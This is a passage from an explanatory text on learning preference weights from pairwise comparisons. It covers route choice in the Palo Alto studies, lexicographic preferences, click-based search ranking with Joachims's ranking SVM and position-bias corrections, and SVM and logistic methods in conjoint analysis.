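The sign of w·d differs from the standard form because w now contains penalties. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so ordinary linear programming software can solve the problem. The solution still has a large margin, but distance is measured differently. With no slack, 1/Σwⱼ is how much we would have to worsen every feature of the preferred route at once to turn the closest comparison into a tie.

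A designer who is sure that every driver cares about time and distance could also require the weight on each of these two features to be at least, say, 10 per cent of the total. This is another linear constraint. To see the effect of each change, suppose a driver chooses once between two routes and prefers the one that is 3 minutes faster but 2 kilometres longer. If time and distance are the only features, the weights must satisfy 3w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1.

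| Method | Weight per minute | Weight per kilometre | What an extra kilometre means to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 0.23 | −0.15 | as good as saving 40 seconds |
| Non-negative weights, smallest sum | 0.33 | 0 | nothing |
| The same, with the 10 per cent minimum | 0.36 | 0.04 | as bad as 7 more seconds |

All three weight vectors fit her choice, which only shows that a kilometre bothers her less than 90 seconds of driving. The differences between the rows come entirely from the method. Minimising a sum of weights tends to give zero weight to any feature that isn't needed to fit the comparisons, as in the second row. The distance weight of exactly 10 per cent in the third row mostly reflects the designer's assumption rather than her choice.

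The 10 per cent minimum also depends on the units. If we measure distance in metres, the minimum makes each metre at least as bad as a ninth of a minute, and no weights can fit her choice without slack. The minimum makes sense only when the features have comparable scales.

Requiring non-negative weights is easier to defend, since few people want a longer drive for its own sake. But a negative weight can reveal that a feature is missing. A driver who avoids an unpleasant road may often take longer routes, and if the features don't describe that road, she will seem to like distance. Requiring non-negative weights would set her distance weight to zero, which looks reasonable and hides the missing feature.

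### Twenty trips in Palo Alto

Rogers and colleagues tested the perceptron with 24 participants and 20 trips between intersections in Palo Alto. Each participant saw four routes per trip on a printed map and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four routes contains six pairwise comparisons, so each participant provided 120.

The researchers measured accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the comparisons into ten parts, trained on nine, and predicted the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. Rogers and colleagues report that the perceptron predicted every participant's choices better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though far from perfectly. A single set of weights trained on all 2,880 comparisons did little better than guessing.

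People's trade-offs varied widely, so it isn't surprising that one set of weights suited few of them. The perceptron may also have contributed to the poor result, because it isn't designed to find the best compromise between conflicting comparisons. Langley's later lecture, *Adaptive User Interfaces for Personalized Services*, also reports that personal models predicted better than general ones, even when the general ones were trained on more data.

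The accuracy figures may be too high, depending on how the researchers divided the data. The six comparisons from a ranking are not independent, although Rogers and colleagues say they are. If a driver ranks the routes A, B, C, D, any linear utility that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so predicting that last comparison is not a real test. Three of the six comparisons in each ranking follow from the others in this way.

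Neither Rogers and colleagues nor Rogers and Langley say how they divided the comparisons into ten parts. If they did so at random, then for each comparison in the test part, on average between four and five of the other five comparisons from the same ranking would be in the training data. Holding out two whole trips at a time would be a stricter test.

The perceptron also made errors on its own training data. Rogers and Langley concluded that no weights could fit all the answers, but the errors could have occurred because training stopped too early. A linear-programming test would show whether such weights exist.

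Any conflicts must be mainly between different trips, because with four features and only four routes, some weights will fit almost any ranking of a single trip if negative weights are allowed. The same weights can fail to fit all 20 trips. A driver may have been inconsistent, or may have disliked a particular road that appeared on only some maps. Rogers and colleagues planned to repeat some questions in later studies, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

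Fiechter and Rogers also tested their SVM method on real users and report that it performed well. Good predictions alone would not show that the large margin was responsible, because the perceptron, which does not maximize the margin, had also beaten guessing.

### Ranking the features instead of weighing them

A person with *lexicographic preferences* compares two options on the most important feature first and looks at the next feature only if the options tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. If time comes first for a driver, she will take a route that is one second faster no matter how many more turns it has, so she has no trade-off rate between time and turns.

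Psychologists study a similar rule called Take The Best. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes it as using only the first feature on which two options differ and ignoring the size of the difference. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that ignoring the other features is unreasonable mainly when the options barely differ on the first, as when a buyer who ranks price first rejects a phone with a much better camera because it costs slightly more. If buyers don't face such close cases, the rule may serve them well.

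A weighted sum can imitate a lexicographic rule when the weights are steep enough. Suppose a driver looks at turns first and then at intersections, and no route has more than 99 intersections. The cost

c = 100 × turns + intersections

always puts the routes in her order. A route with 3 turns and 99 intersections costs 399, and one with 4 turns and no intersections costs 400. In general, the smallest possible difference on one feature must outweigh the largest possible total difference on all the less important ones. Any finite set of routes has a smallest non-zero difference and a largest one, so suitable weights always exist. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) makes the related point that Take The Best requires features whose importance differs by orders of magnitude, so no two can be equally important.

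The weights learned from choices will often be less steep than this. Suppose a driver always prefers the faster route, and the routes in each of her comparisons differ by at least a minute and at most ten turns. Any weights that make a turn equivalent to less than 6 seconds of travel time will fit her choices. If a turn is equivalent to 5 seconds, the model will predict that she accepts 10 extra seconds to avoid ten turns, which she would refuse. To distinguish a lexicographic driver from one who weighs features, a researcher needs pairs of routes that nearly tie on the leading feature and differ greatly on the others. Without such pairs, a weighted sum may predict a driver's choices accurately even though she never weighs one feature against another.

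When the features are continuous, a linear utility function cannot reproduce lexicographic preferences, because whatever the weights, a small enough difference in time changes the utility by less than one turn does. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function, linear or not, can represent lexicographic preferences over two continuous features.

To see why, suppose such a function u exists for a driver who compares routes by time and uses distance only to break ties. For every driving time t, she prefers a 1-kilometre route to a 2-kilometre route, so u(t, 1) > u(t, 2), and there is a gap between the two values. For any longer time t′, she prefers the 2-kilometre route at time t to the 1-kilometre route at t′, so u(t, 2) > u(t′, 1), and the gap for t lies entirely above the gap for t′. The gaps for different times therefore never overlap. Each gap contains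 a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each driving time would have its own fraction. But we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and no such list can include every time on a continuous scale, so u cannot exist.

The impossibility result assumes that utilities are real numbers. Rizza shows that lexicographic orderings have utility functions if the values can come from a larger number system. Roughly, a kilometre in such a system can be worth something, but less than any fraction of a second. The impossibility matters little for real navigation data, because computers store times and distances with limited precision and the set of routes is finite.

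A more realistic driver might ignore small differences. She compares times first, but treats routes less than a minute apart as equal and then chooses the one with fewer turns. This is a *lexicographic semiorder*, a rule that *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses to generate simulated choices. It avoids absurd sacrifices for one second, but it can produce a cycle with only three routes:

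| Route | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10.8 | 6 |
| C | 11.6 | 3 |

The driver prefers route B to A and C to B because the times are close and she wants fewer turns. But A is 1.6 minutes faster than C, so she prefers A to C. No utility function can fit these three choices, even though she follows a clear rule and would give the same answers again.

### Learning from the routes people drive

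Rogers and colleagues proposed that the program could also learn while the driver was on the road. If she left the route the program had predicted, it would record a preference for the one she drove. They expected more errors in such data, because she might be lost or following someone else's directions. She also may not have known that the predicted route existed.

Later researchers pursued this idea on a larger scale. In *Navigation Made Personal* (2016), Delling, Goldberg and colleagues inferred driving preferences from GPS records. *A human centric machine learning based personalized route choice prediction* used navigation data from 30,837 drivers in Daegu, South Korea, and combined the two approaches the Palo Alto researchers had compared. Its linear model starts from preferences drivers share and adapts them to each person. The model predicted at least as well as existing methods when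 it had little data about a driver, and up to 7 per cent better when it had more.

Google Maps also learns from the routes people take, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method infers what people want from their behaviour, so they don't have to rank routes on a printed map. According to The Decoder, the method's route suggestions were 16 to 24 per cent more accurate than those of the existing Maps system.

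## Learning search rankings from clicks

Search engines also collect people's choices without asking for them, by logging which links each user clicks and which they ignore. These logs are easy to collect, whereas few users will grade search results on request. In 2002 Joachims used such logs to train the ranking SVM.

### From clicks to comparisons

A click doesn't show that a page is relevant in any absolute sense. Joachims cites data from LASER, an earlier search engine that used three ranking methods of clearly different quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three methods (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently click the most promising of the links they look at, however good or bad those links are.

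A click can still suggest that a user prefers one link to others on the page. In Joachims's example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. If the user read the list from the top, he skipped link 2 before clicking on link 3, so he probably found link 3 more promising. Joachims's rule is that a user prefers a clicked link to every unclicked link above it. Here the rule gives five comparisons: link 3 over link 2, and link 7 over links 2, 4, 5 and 6. It does not rank the three clicked links against each other or compare links 8 to 10 with any others, since the user may not have seen them.

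*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005, reprinted 2017) combined eye tracking with manual relevance judgements and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, report that 36 students whose eyes were tracked while they searched with Google did usually read the results from top to bottom. With 16 more participants, they checked the rule against judges who had ordered the same pages by relevance. The rule's comparisons agreed with the judges 78.2 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 86.4 per cent of the time. About one comparison in five therefore points the wrong way, and the slack in the SVM allows for such errors.

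A more serious problem is that the preferred link is always the lower of the two. Radlinski and Joachims point out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that reversing the displayed list therefore satisfies every comparison.

Suppose 100 people see links A, B and C in that order, read all three, and click only on their favourite. Sixty click on A, 30 on B and 10 on C. The clicks on A produce no comparisons, because no link is above it. The clicks on B produce 30 comparisons of B over A, and the clicks on C produce 10 of C over A and 10 of C over B. The order C, B, A fits all 50 comparisons, although it reverses the links' popularity. Each comparison is correct for the person who made it, but the rule never produces a comparison that favours a link over one below it.

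To keep the learned ranking close to the original one, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for every clicked page. Each one ranks the clicked page above a page drawn at random from all the candidates for that query. Most of these comparisons should be true, and they mostly favour pages that were already near the top, so a reversed ranking would violate many of them. They also far outnumber the real comparisons. The user who clicked on links 1, 3 and 7 contributes 5 real comparisons and 150 artificial ones.

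### Counting misordered pairs

The features in web search describe how well a page matches a query, for example by counting the words they share. The same page therefore has a different feature vector for each query, and it makes sense to compare pages only within one query. A click in a search for "rare books" does not show whether that page suits its query better than another page suits "train times". Joachims contrasts this with the grades that Herbrich and colleagues studied, which put all objects on a single scale. In web search, two pages with identical feature vectors can rank very differently for different queries.

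Joachims measures how well a learned ranking matches the one a user wants with Kendall's τ,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Five pages form ten pairs, so if three pairs are in opposite orders, τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A click log reveals the user's order for only some pairs, and the goal becomes a low Q on those pairs.

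Minimising Q directly is NP-hard. Each comparison requires w·d > 0, which rules out half of all possible directions for w, and the best w satisfies as many of these requirements as possible. When they conflict, the program has to choose which to violate. Q changes only where w·d = 0 for some comparison, and these boundaries divide the possible directions into regions. With two features, the program could try one direction from each region, but with thousands of features there are far too many regions. Testing small changes in w doesn't usually show which way to move either, because Q stays the same. These difficulties don't prove that the problem is NP-hard, but Joachims does so by generalising an earlier result about training single artificial neurons.

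The SVM minimises the total slack instead, which is a convex problem, but the weights with the least slack need not make the fewest errors. Suppose one weight vector misorders one pair, with w·d = −5, and another of the same length misorders three pairs, each with w·d = −0.1. If all other comparisons have no slack, the totals are 6 and 3.3, so the SVM's objective is lower for the weights that make three errors.

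### The Striver experiments

Joachims tested the method with a search engine called Striver, which had no index of its own. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, collected their top 100 links, ranked them by a weighted sum of features and showed the first 50. Thirty-eight features recorded how the five engines had ranked a page, and three measured how well its title and address matched the query. About 20,000 others, nearly all yes-or-no, described properties such as the page's domain and country.

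The first experiment used Joachims's own searches from October 2001, for which Striver showed merged results from Google and MSNSearch. He collected 112 queries with at least one click, trained the SVM on some of them and tested it on comparisons from the rest. With up to 80 training queries, the share of test comparisons that the SVM misordered fell to about 10 per cent, well below that of Google's or MSNSearch's own rankings.

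Most of the test comparisons were probably artificial, which made them easier to predict. The merged list puts one page above another whenever both engines do, so every real comparison contradicts at least one engine. On real comparisons alone, the engines' error rates would add up to at least 100 per cent, but both are below 25 per cent on Joachims's chart.

In the second experiment, about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. Their clicks between 31 October and 20 November 2001 yielded 260 training queries. Joachims then compared the learned ranking with Google, MSNSearch and Toprank, a simple method that lists the first results of all five engines, then the second results, and so on.

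For each query, Striver merged the learned ranking with one of the other three. At any point down the page, a user had seen almost the same number of links from the top of each ranking. Users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from. If they click more often on links from one ranking, they presumably prefer it.

| Learned ranking against | Queries with more clicks on learned | Queries with fewer | Equal | No clicks |
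|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The comparison with Toprank is the best test of the learning itself, because Toprank and the learned ranking both had information from five engines, while Google and MSNSearch each had only their own. The significance test treats the queries as independent, although a small group of colleagues made them all. The results also don't show that the weights would suit anyone else. Joachims sees specialising to one group as an advantage, since a general search engine has to use one ranking function for everybody.

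### Reading the weights

Because the utility is linear, we can inspect what the SVM learned. These are some of the largest positive and negative weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Similarity of title and query (0 to 1) | 0.60 |
| In Google's top 10 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of address and query (0 to 1) | 0.24 |
| On CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers | 0.22 |
| German address (.de) | 0.17 |
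| Length of address, per 30 characters | −0.17 |
| In no engine's top 10 | −0.32 |
| Ranked first by no engine | −0.38 |

The weights seem reasonable for computer scientists in Germany. They also imply trade-off rates between features. For example, a page on CiteSeer can tie with another page whose address is about 39 characters shorter, because 0.22/0.17 × 30 ≈ 39.

Several features overlap, so we can't always interpret their weights separately. If a page is outside every engine's top 10, no engine ranks it first either, so it loses 0.32 + 0.38 = 0.70 in total. A perfect match between its title and the query adds only 0.60, which doesn't make up for the loss.

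The artificial comparisons probably influenced these rank weights too. Users could only click pages that Striver showed them, while the random pages came from the whole set of candidates, many of which nobody saw. Even if users had clicked the displayed links at random, the clicked pages would have had better ranks than the random ones. The weight of 0.48 for Google's top 10 is therefore weak evidence that these users trusted Google's rankings.

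### Later work on position bias

People click on links near the top of the results partly because of their position. Radlinski and Joachims report a study in which some participants saw Google's results in the normal order and others saw the top two swapped. When the second link on the page was the more relevant one, participants still clicked more often on the first. In 20 such searches with the normal order, they clicked the first link 7 times and the second 4 times. In 36 with the swapped order, they clicked the first link 12 times and the second 9 times.

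One remedy, used in *Query Chains*, is to require every weight on a page's original rank to be at least a fixed positive number, much as a route planner can assume that drivers dislike distance. Radlinski and Joachims used 28 features for the original rank, including "in the top 1", "in the top 2" and "in the top 100". The page originally ranked first has all 28, so another page can overtake it only if the clicks provide enough evidence.

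They also drew comparisons from repeated searches. If a user finds nothing useful, rewords the query and then clicks on a page, she would presumably have liked to see that page the first time. They therefore treated it as a better result for the first query than the pages she saw then. On the Cornell University library's search engine, the resulting ranking got more clicks than the original one on 392 queries and fewer on 239, with 579 ties. It also got more clicks than a ranking trained without the reworded queries, by 211 queries to 160.

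Restricting the weights prevents a reversed ranking but leaves the data biased. *Minimally Invasive Randomization* changes how the engine collects the data. The engine divides the results into neighbouring pairs, swaps the links in each pair with probability one half, and counts only clicks on the lower link. Each link is the lower one about half the time, so position favours neither, and the link that gets more clicks from the lower place is the more relevant one. Radlinski and Joachims prove this assuming that clicks depend on the relevance of the pages shown and that the clicked page's relevance matters more than that of the page above it. No result moves more than one place, so users hardly notice.

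*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) keeps the linear ranking SVM but changes its penalty. The method compares each clicked page with every other candidate for the query, including those below it. In the example with 100 people, this gives 60 comparisons of A over B and 30 of B over A, so A, the favourite, ranks first.

This works without further correction only if everyone reads the whole list. If only a third of people look as far as C, then C gets only a third of the clicks it deserves, so each of them should count three times. In general, if q is the probability that a user looks at the position of the clicked link, the click counts 1/q times. The problem for n clicks is to

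minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σⱼ (1/qⱼ) Σ ξ,

where the inner sum adds up the slack of all the comparisons from click j. The constraints are the same as before. A link that people see with probability q has an average influence of q × 1/q = 1, wherever the engine displays it.

To estimate q, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one at a random position and measured how much the click rate of the former top result dropped. They estimated that q at position 21 was about 12 per cent of its value at the top. They tested the method on a search engine for scientific articles, where its rankings got more clicks than those from the existing hand-set weights on 87 queries and fewer on 48. Compared with an SVM trained on the same clicks without the correction, its rankings got more clicks on 95 queries and fewer on 60.

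In the simulations, the corrected SVM improved steadily with more clicks, while the uncorrected one hardly improved. With few clicks the uncorrected SVM did better, because a few clicks with large values of 1/q can distort the corrected SVM's weights. Setting a minimum for q reduces this problem. The estimates of q also assume a simple model in which only a link's position determines whether people look at it. The simulations suggest that overestimating q for low positions does little harm, but underestimating it can do a lot.

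*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) applied the same kind of correction to eBay search. Models with the correction did significantly better than an uncorrected model, though only on offline measures.

### Training without listing every pair

A set of n ranked items can produce up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items. Joachims notes that the number of comparisons his rule produces from clicks grows only in proportion to the number of queries, provided that people click on a limited number of links per query. Large collections of graded documents are harder to train on. Airola, Pahikkala and Salakoski (2010) write in *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* that adapting a standard solver for the dual problem gives a training time that grows at least with the fourth power of the number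 of items, so doubling the items makes training take at least 16 times as long.

Joachims (2006), in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, avoids the list of pairs by counting how often each document appears in a pair with positive slack. Suppose three relevant documents have the totals 3, 1 and 0 under the current weights, and two irrelevant ones have 0.5 and −2. Of the six pairs, only (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) have a gap below 1. Each of the two relevant documents appears once in these pairs and the irrelevant one appears twice, so the total slack is

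2 − (1×1 + 1×0) + 2×0.5 = 2.

Checking the pairs one by one gives the same answer, 0.5 + 1.5. If the program sorts the documents by their totals, it can find all the counts by moving down the list, without checking every pair. It also uses the counts to work out how to change the weights. The time for each round grows roughly in proportion to n log n, and the maximum number of rounds does not depend on n. Joachims reports that the method easily handles hundreds of thousands of documents, while earlier programs had trouble with a few thousand.

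This method needs a separate pass for each grade, which is slow when nearly every document has its own score. Airola and colleagues remove the extra passes by keeping the scores in a balanced search tree, which can quickly count how many entries are above or below a given value. Sculley, in *Large Scale Learning to Rank*, more simply trains on a random sample of the pairs. He found that this reduced training time by orders of magnitude with no observable loss in ranking quality.

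Speed is now the main reason to choose a linear ranking SVM for search. In *Large-scale Linear RankSVM*, Lee and Lin recommend it as a quick baseline that can be competitive on large, sparse data, but note that combinations of many decision trees often rank web pages better. All the winning teams in Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition used such combinations. Researchers still use pairwise judgements to train other kinds of ranking model. For example, zELO, a 2025 method, fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between documents to score each document.

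## SVMs and logistic models in consumer surveys

A market researcher can design the comparisons people make, whereas a search engine's logs only cover the links it showed, in the order it showed them. In *conjoint analysis*, a survey method that marketers have used since the early 1970s, people judge several versions of a product, and an analyst estimates how much each property contributes to their judgements. A camera maker might use the results to estimate whether buyers would pay more for a longer battery life.

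### From product choices to difference vectors

In the choice-based form of the method, respondents choose one of a few products in each question. Every product combines several *attributes*, such as price and resolution, and each attribute has a few *levels*, such as $200 and $300. *Simultaneous preference estimation and heterogeneity control for choice-based conjoint* (López, Maldonado and Montoya, 2017) uses a survey in which 125 people answered 20 questions about digital cameras. Each question offered four cameras, which differed in price, resolution, battery life, optical zoom and size. Each attribute had four levels.

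The analyst gives every level its own feature, which is 1 if the product has that level and 0 if it doesn't, so a camera has 20 features. The weight of a level is its *partworth*, and the utility of a camera is the sum of its five partworths. Because 2, 3, 4 and 5 megapixels have separate weights, the step from 2 to 3 can add more utility than the step from 4 to 5. In the job seeker example, days at home had a single weight, so each extra day added the same utility.

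Suppose a respondent chooses a $300 camera with 5 megapixels over a $200 camera with 3 megapixels that is otherwise the same. The difference vector has a 1 for "$300" and for "5 megapixels", a −1 for "$200" and for "3 megapixels", and zeros elsewhere. The SVM's requirement w·d ≥ 1 becomes

(w for $300 − w for $200) + (w for 5 MP − w for 3 MP) ≥ 1,

so the better resolution must be worth more to her than the $100 she could have saved. As with the driving routes, one choice out of four gives three comparisons, so 20 questions give 60.

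The choices only determine differences between the partworths of an attribute's levels. Adding 5 to the partworth of every price would raise every camera's total by 5 and change no decision. In an SVM, the partworths of each attribute add up to zero, because the weight vector is a sum of difference vectors and the entries for each attribute in a difference vector add up to zero. A partworth of zero therefore means that a level is average among those in the survey, not that it is worthless.

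Estimating a separate weight for every level requires a lot of data. Chapelle and Harchaoui, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, point out that a survey usually has more weights to estimate than questions per respondent. Traditional methods therefore estimated one set of partworths for the whole population.

Marketing researchers were fitting partworths by optimisation long before SVMs existed. In *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser mention Linmap, a linear programming method that Srinivasan and Shocker published in 1973. They also describe a study in which respondents could choose real laptop bags worth about $100. Partworths estimated with another optimisation method predicted these choices quite accurately and seem to have matched the bags' market shares after launch.

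### The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

The main alternative to the SVM's penalty comes from a model of how likely each choice is. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, every option has a positive strength, and people choose A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an option is exp(w·x), the formula simplifies to

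P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)).

For questions with more than two products, the *multinomial logit model* divides exp(w·x) for the chosen product by the sum of exp(w·x) over all products in the question.

The analyst fits the model by finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For pairs, this is the same as minimising the sum of the *logistic loss*, ln(1 + exp(−w·d)), over all comparisons. The utility is the same weighted sum as in the SVM, and only the penalty differs.

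| Utility gap w·d | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |

Once the preferred option leads by 1, the comparison has no influence on the SVM's weights. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so every comparison has some influence on the logistic model's weights. This influence is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.73 for a gap of −1. In the SVM, every comparison with a gap below 1 has the same influence, C.

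In a logistic model, a longer weight vector describes a customer who follows her utility more consistently. For the woman who chose (5, 4) over (6, 1), the weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) both give (5, 4) the higher utility, but the first implies that she chooses it 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent. An SVM gives no such probabilities, so it can predict which camera a single customer will choose, but not how likely she is to choose the other.

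The two losses also treat contradictory answers differently. When the second job seeker gave opposite answers about (4, 3) and (5, 2), the answers cancelled in the SVM, and the estimated value of a home day dropped to an arbitrary 5,000. The combined logistic loss of two opposite answers is smallest when the options tie. Without a penalty on long weight vectors, his logistic estimate therefore approaches a more sensible 10,000 per home day, the value at which the two offers are equally good.

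If a respondent prefers (4, 3) in two answers out of three, the logistic loss is smallest at a gap of ln 2 (about 0.69), which corresponds to a probability of two thirds. The hinge loss is smallest at a gap of 1, as it would be if he preferred (4, 3) in all three answers.

### How gradient descent connects the two

With consistent data, the two losses can lead to the same trade-off rates. If some weights fit every comparison, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling those weights makes every recorded choice more probable. A program that keeps reducing the loss will therefore keep increasing the length of the weight vector. One such method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that, under this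 method, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which an SVM finds when it allows no slack.

Each gradient step adds a small multiple of Σ(1 − P)d to the weights. When the weight vector is long, 1 − P is close to exp(−w·d), so a comparison with a gap w·d of 10 has about 1/150 of the influence of one with a gap of 5. The comparisons with the smallest gaps, which are the SVM's support vectors, eventually determine almost the whole step.

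For the man's original three choices, the SVM's weights were (1, 2), which value a home day at 20,000. Gradient descent starting from zero first moves in the direction (4, 1), the sum of his difference vectors, which values a home day at 2,500. With a step size of 0.1, the value rises to about 7,700 after 10 steps, 18,800 after 1,000 and 19,500 after 100,000. Soudry and colleagues show that the difference between the direction of the gradient descent weights and that of the SVM's weights shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps.

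The theorem does not cover conflicting comparisons. The two methods can disagree on these, as they did about the man's opposite answers. The theorem also assumes that the program never stops and has no penalty on large weights, but analysts use such penalties or stop early. Some other ways of updating the weights, such as the popular Adam method, may not lead to the maximum margin. The theorem applies to weighted sums, not neural networks.

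In a short survey, there is often a set of weights that fits all of a respondent's answers. In Chapelle and Harchaoui's simulations, each respondent answers four questions about four products each, which gives 12 difference vectors. The products have four attributes with four levels each, and because only differences between levels matter, there are 12 free weights. Unless one difference vector is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights will fit any answers, even random ones, so a perfect fit to one respondent's answers is no evidence that the estimated weights are right.

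### Learning from other respondents

When someone has answered few questions, other people's answers can help to estimate her preferences. The standard way to do this in conjoint analysis is *hierarchical Bayes*. It assumes that the respondents' weight vectors follow a normal distribution around a population average and that each person chooses according to the multinomial logit model. The method estimates the average, the spread and everyone's weights together, usually by sampling thousands of plausible values in turn and averaging them. The fewer answers a person has given, the closer her estimated weights are to the population average.

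An SVM can do something similar. Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia trained one SVM per respondent and then averaged each person's weights with the mean of everyone's weights. Chapelle and Harchaoui added everybody else's answers to each respondent's training data, but with a lower penalty for getting them wrong. López and colleagues estimate all the weights in a single problem,

minimise ½ Σ (‖wᵢ‖² + θ‖wᵢ − w₀‖²) + C Σ ξ,

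where wᵢ is the weight vector of respondent i, w₀ is a shared vector, and the slack ξ adds up over everyone's comparisons. At the solution, w₀ is the average of all the wᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

wᵢ = (θw₀ + Σ αd) / (1 + θ),

where the sum covers only that person's own comparisons. Someone who has answered nothing gets a shortened copy of the population's weights, which predicts the same choices as the population average. An ordinary SVM would give her zero weights.

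Suppose θ = 1, C = 1 and the population average is (1, 2), so that people on average value a home day at 20,000. A new respondent's weights start at (0.5, 1). If he makes the obvious choice and prefers (6, 3) to (4, 2), the gap is already 2, so his weights don't change. An ordinary SVM trained on this choice alone would value a home day at 5,000. If the respondent instead prefers (5, 2) to (4, 3), his weights move to (1, 0.5), and the estimate drops to 5,000 because his answer contradicts the average.

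López and colleagues measured the benefit with four simulated surveys and two real ones. Each simulated survey had 200 respondents, who made 12 choices among three products with ten attributes. The researchers trained each method on the first ten choices and tested it on the last two. The first real survey, about cameras, used 16 questions for training and four for testing. The second, about a product its maker kept confidential, had 602 respondents and used ten choices for training and two for testing. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly.

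| Survey | SVM, no pooling | SVM, averaged afterwards | SVM, joint estimation | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, low noise, 2 irrelevant attributes | 54.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| Simulated, low noise, 6 irrelevant attributes | 51.8 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 50.3 |
| Simulated, high noise, 2 irrelevant attributes | 47.3 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 43.5 |
| Simulated, high noise, 6 irrelevant attributes | 44.0 | 52.8 | 51.8 | 41.2 |
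| Digital cameras | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 58.0 |
| Confidential product | 58.6 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 57.2 |

Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the cameras and 33 per cent elsewhere. In the simulations, joint estimation raised the SVM's predictive accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Without it, the SVM fitted at least 98 per cent of the simulated training choices but predicted only about half of the new ones. The gains on real data were smaller, about 5 points for the cameras and 3 for the confidential product. The gain for the confidential product is not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level that López and colleagues use.

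Averaging afterwards, the simplest form of pooling, already provides much of the benefit. Joint estimation did clearly better in only one of the simulations and slightly worse in another.

### Comparisons with hierarchical Bayes

López and colleagues' pooled SVM predicted better than hierarchical Bayes in all six surveys, but on the two real ones the difference was not significant at their 1 per cent level. Strangely, hierarchical Bayes, which pools information, also did worse than the SVM without pooling in four of the six. Their implementation of hierarchical Bayes may have suited these data badly, since other researchers have found the method much harder to beat.

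Chapelle and Harchaoui's results differed between simulated and real data. They first simulated 100 respondents who each answered four questions. They then measured error, where lower is better, as the average distance between the true and estimated partworths after putting both on a common scale.

| Simulated respondents | SVM | Logistic regression | Hierarchical Bayes, sampled | Hierarchical Bayes, fast version |
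|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices, similar tastes | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Noisy choices, varied tastes | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Consistent choices, similar tastes | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Consistent choices, varied tastes | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The SVM was more accurate than standard, sampled hierarchical Bayes in every row. This is a good result for the SVM because the simulated respondents fit the assumptions of hierarchical Bayes. Their weights were normally distributed, and they chose according to the multinomial logit model. The fast version of hierarchical Bayes uses the same model with a simplified description of how tastes vary, and finds the most probable weights instead of sampling. Its errors were within 0.03 of the SVM's in every row.

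They then used 11 real surveys from Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint software. Each had roughly 50 to 1,200 respondents, who answered 6 to 15 questions. The SVM mispredicted fewer choices than sampled hierarchical Bayes in two surveys, the same number in one and more in eight. Averaged over the surveys, the error rates were 36 per cent for the SVM, 30 per cent for sampled hierarchical Bayes and 32 per cent for the fast version. In one survey with four products per question, the SVM was wrong 45 per cent of the time and sampled hierarchical Bayes 25 per cent.

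Chapelle and Harchaoui suggest two reasons for the SVM's weaker results. The first is that they chose its penalties once for the whole population. The second is that they had removed questions in which people rejected every product, which left some respondents with far fewer answers than others, and the SVM may be more sensitive to this. Speed is not a strong argument for the SVM either, because it took 4.7 seconds to train on average, compared with 19 minutes for the sampled method but only 1.8 seconds for the fast version of hierarchical Bayes.

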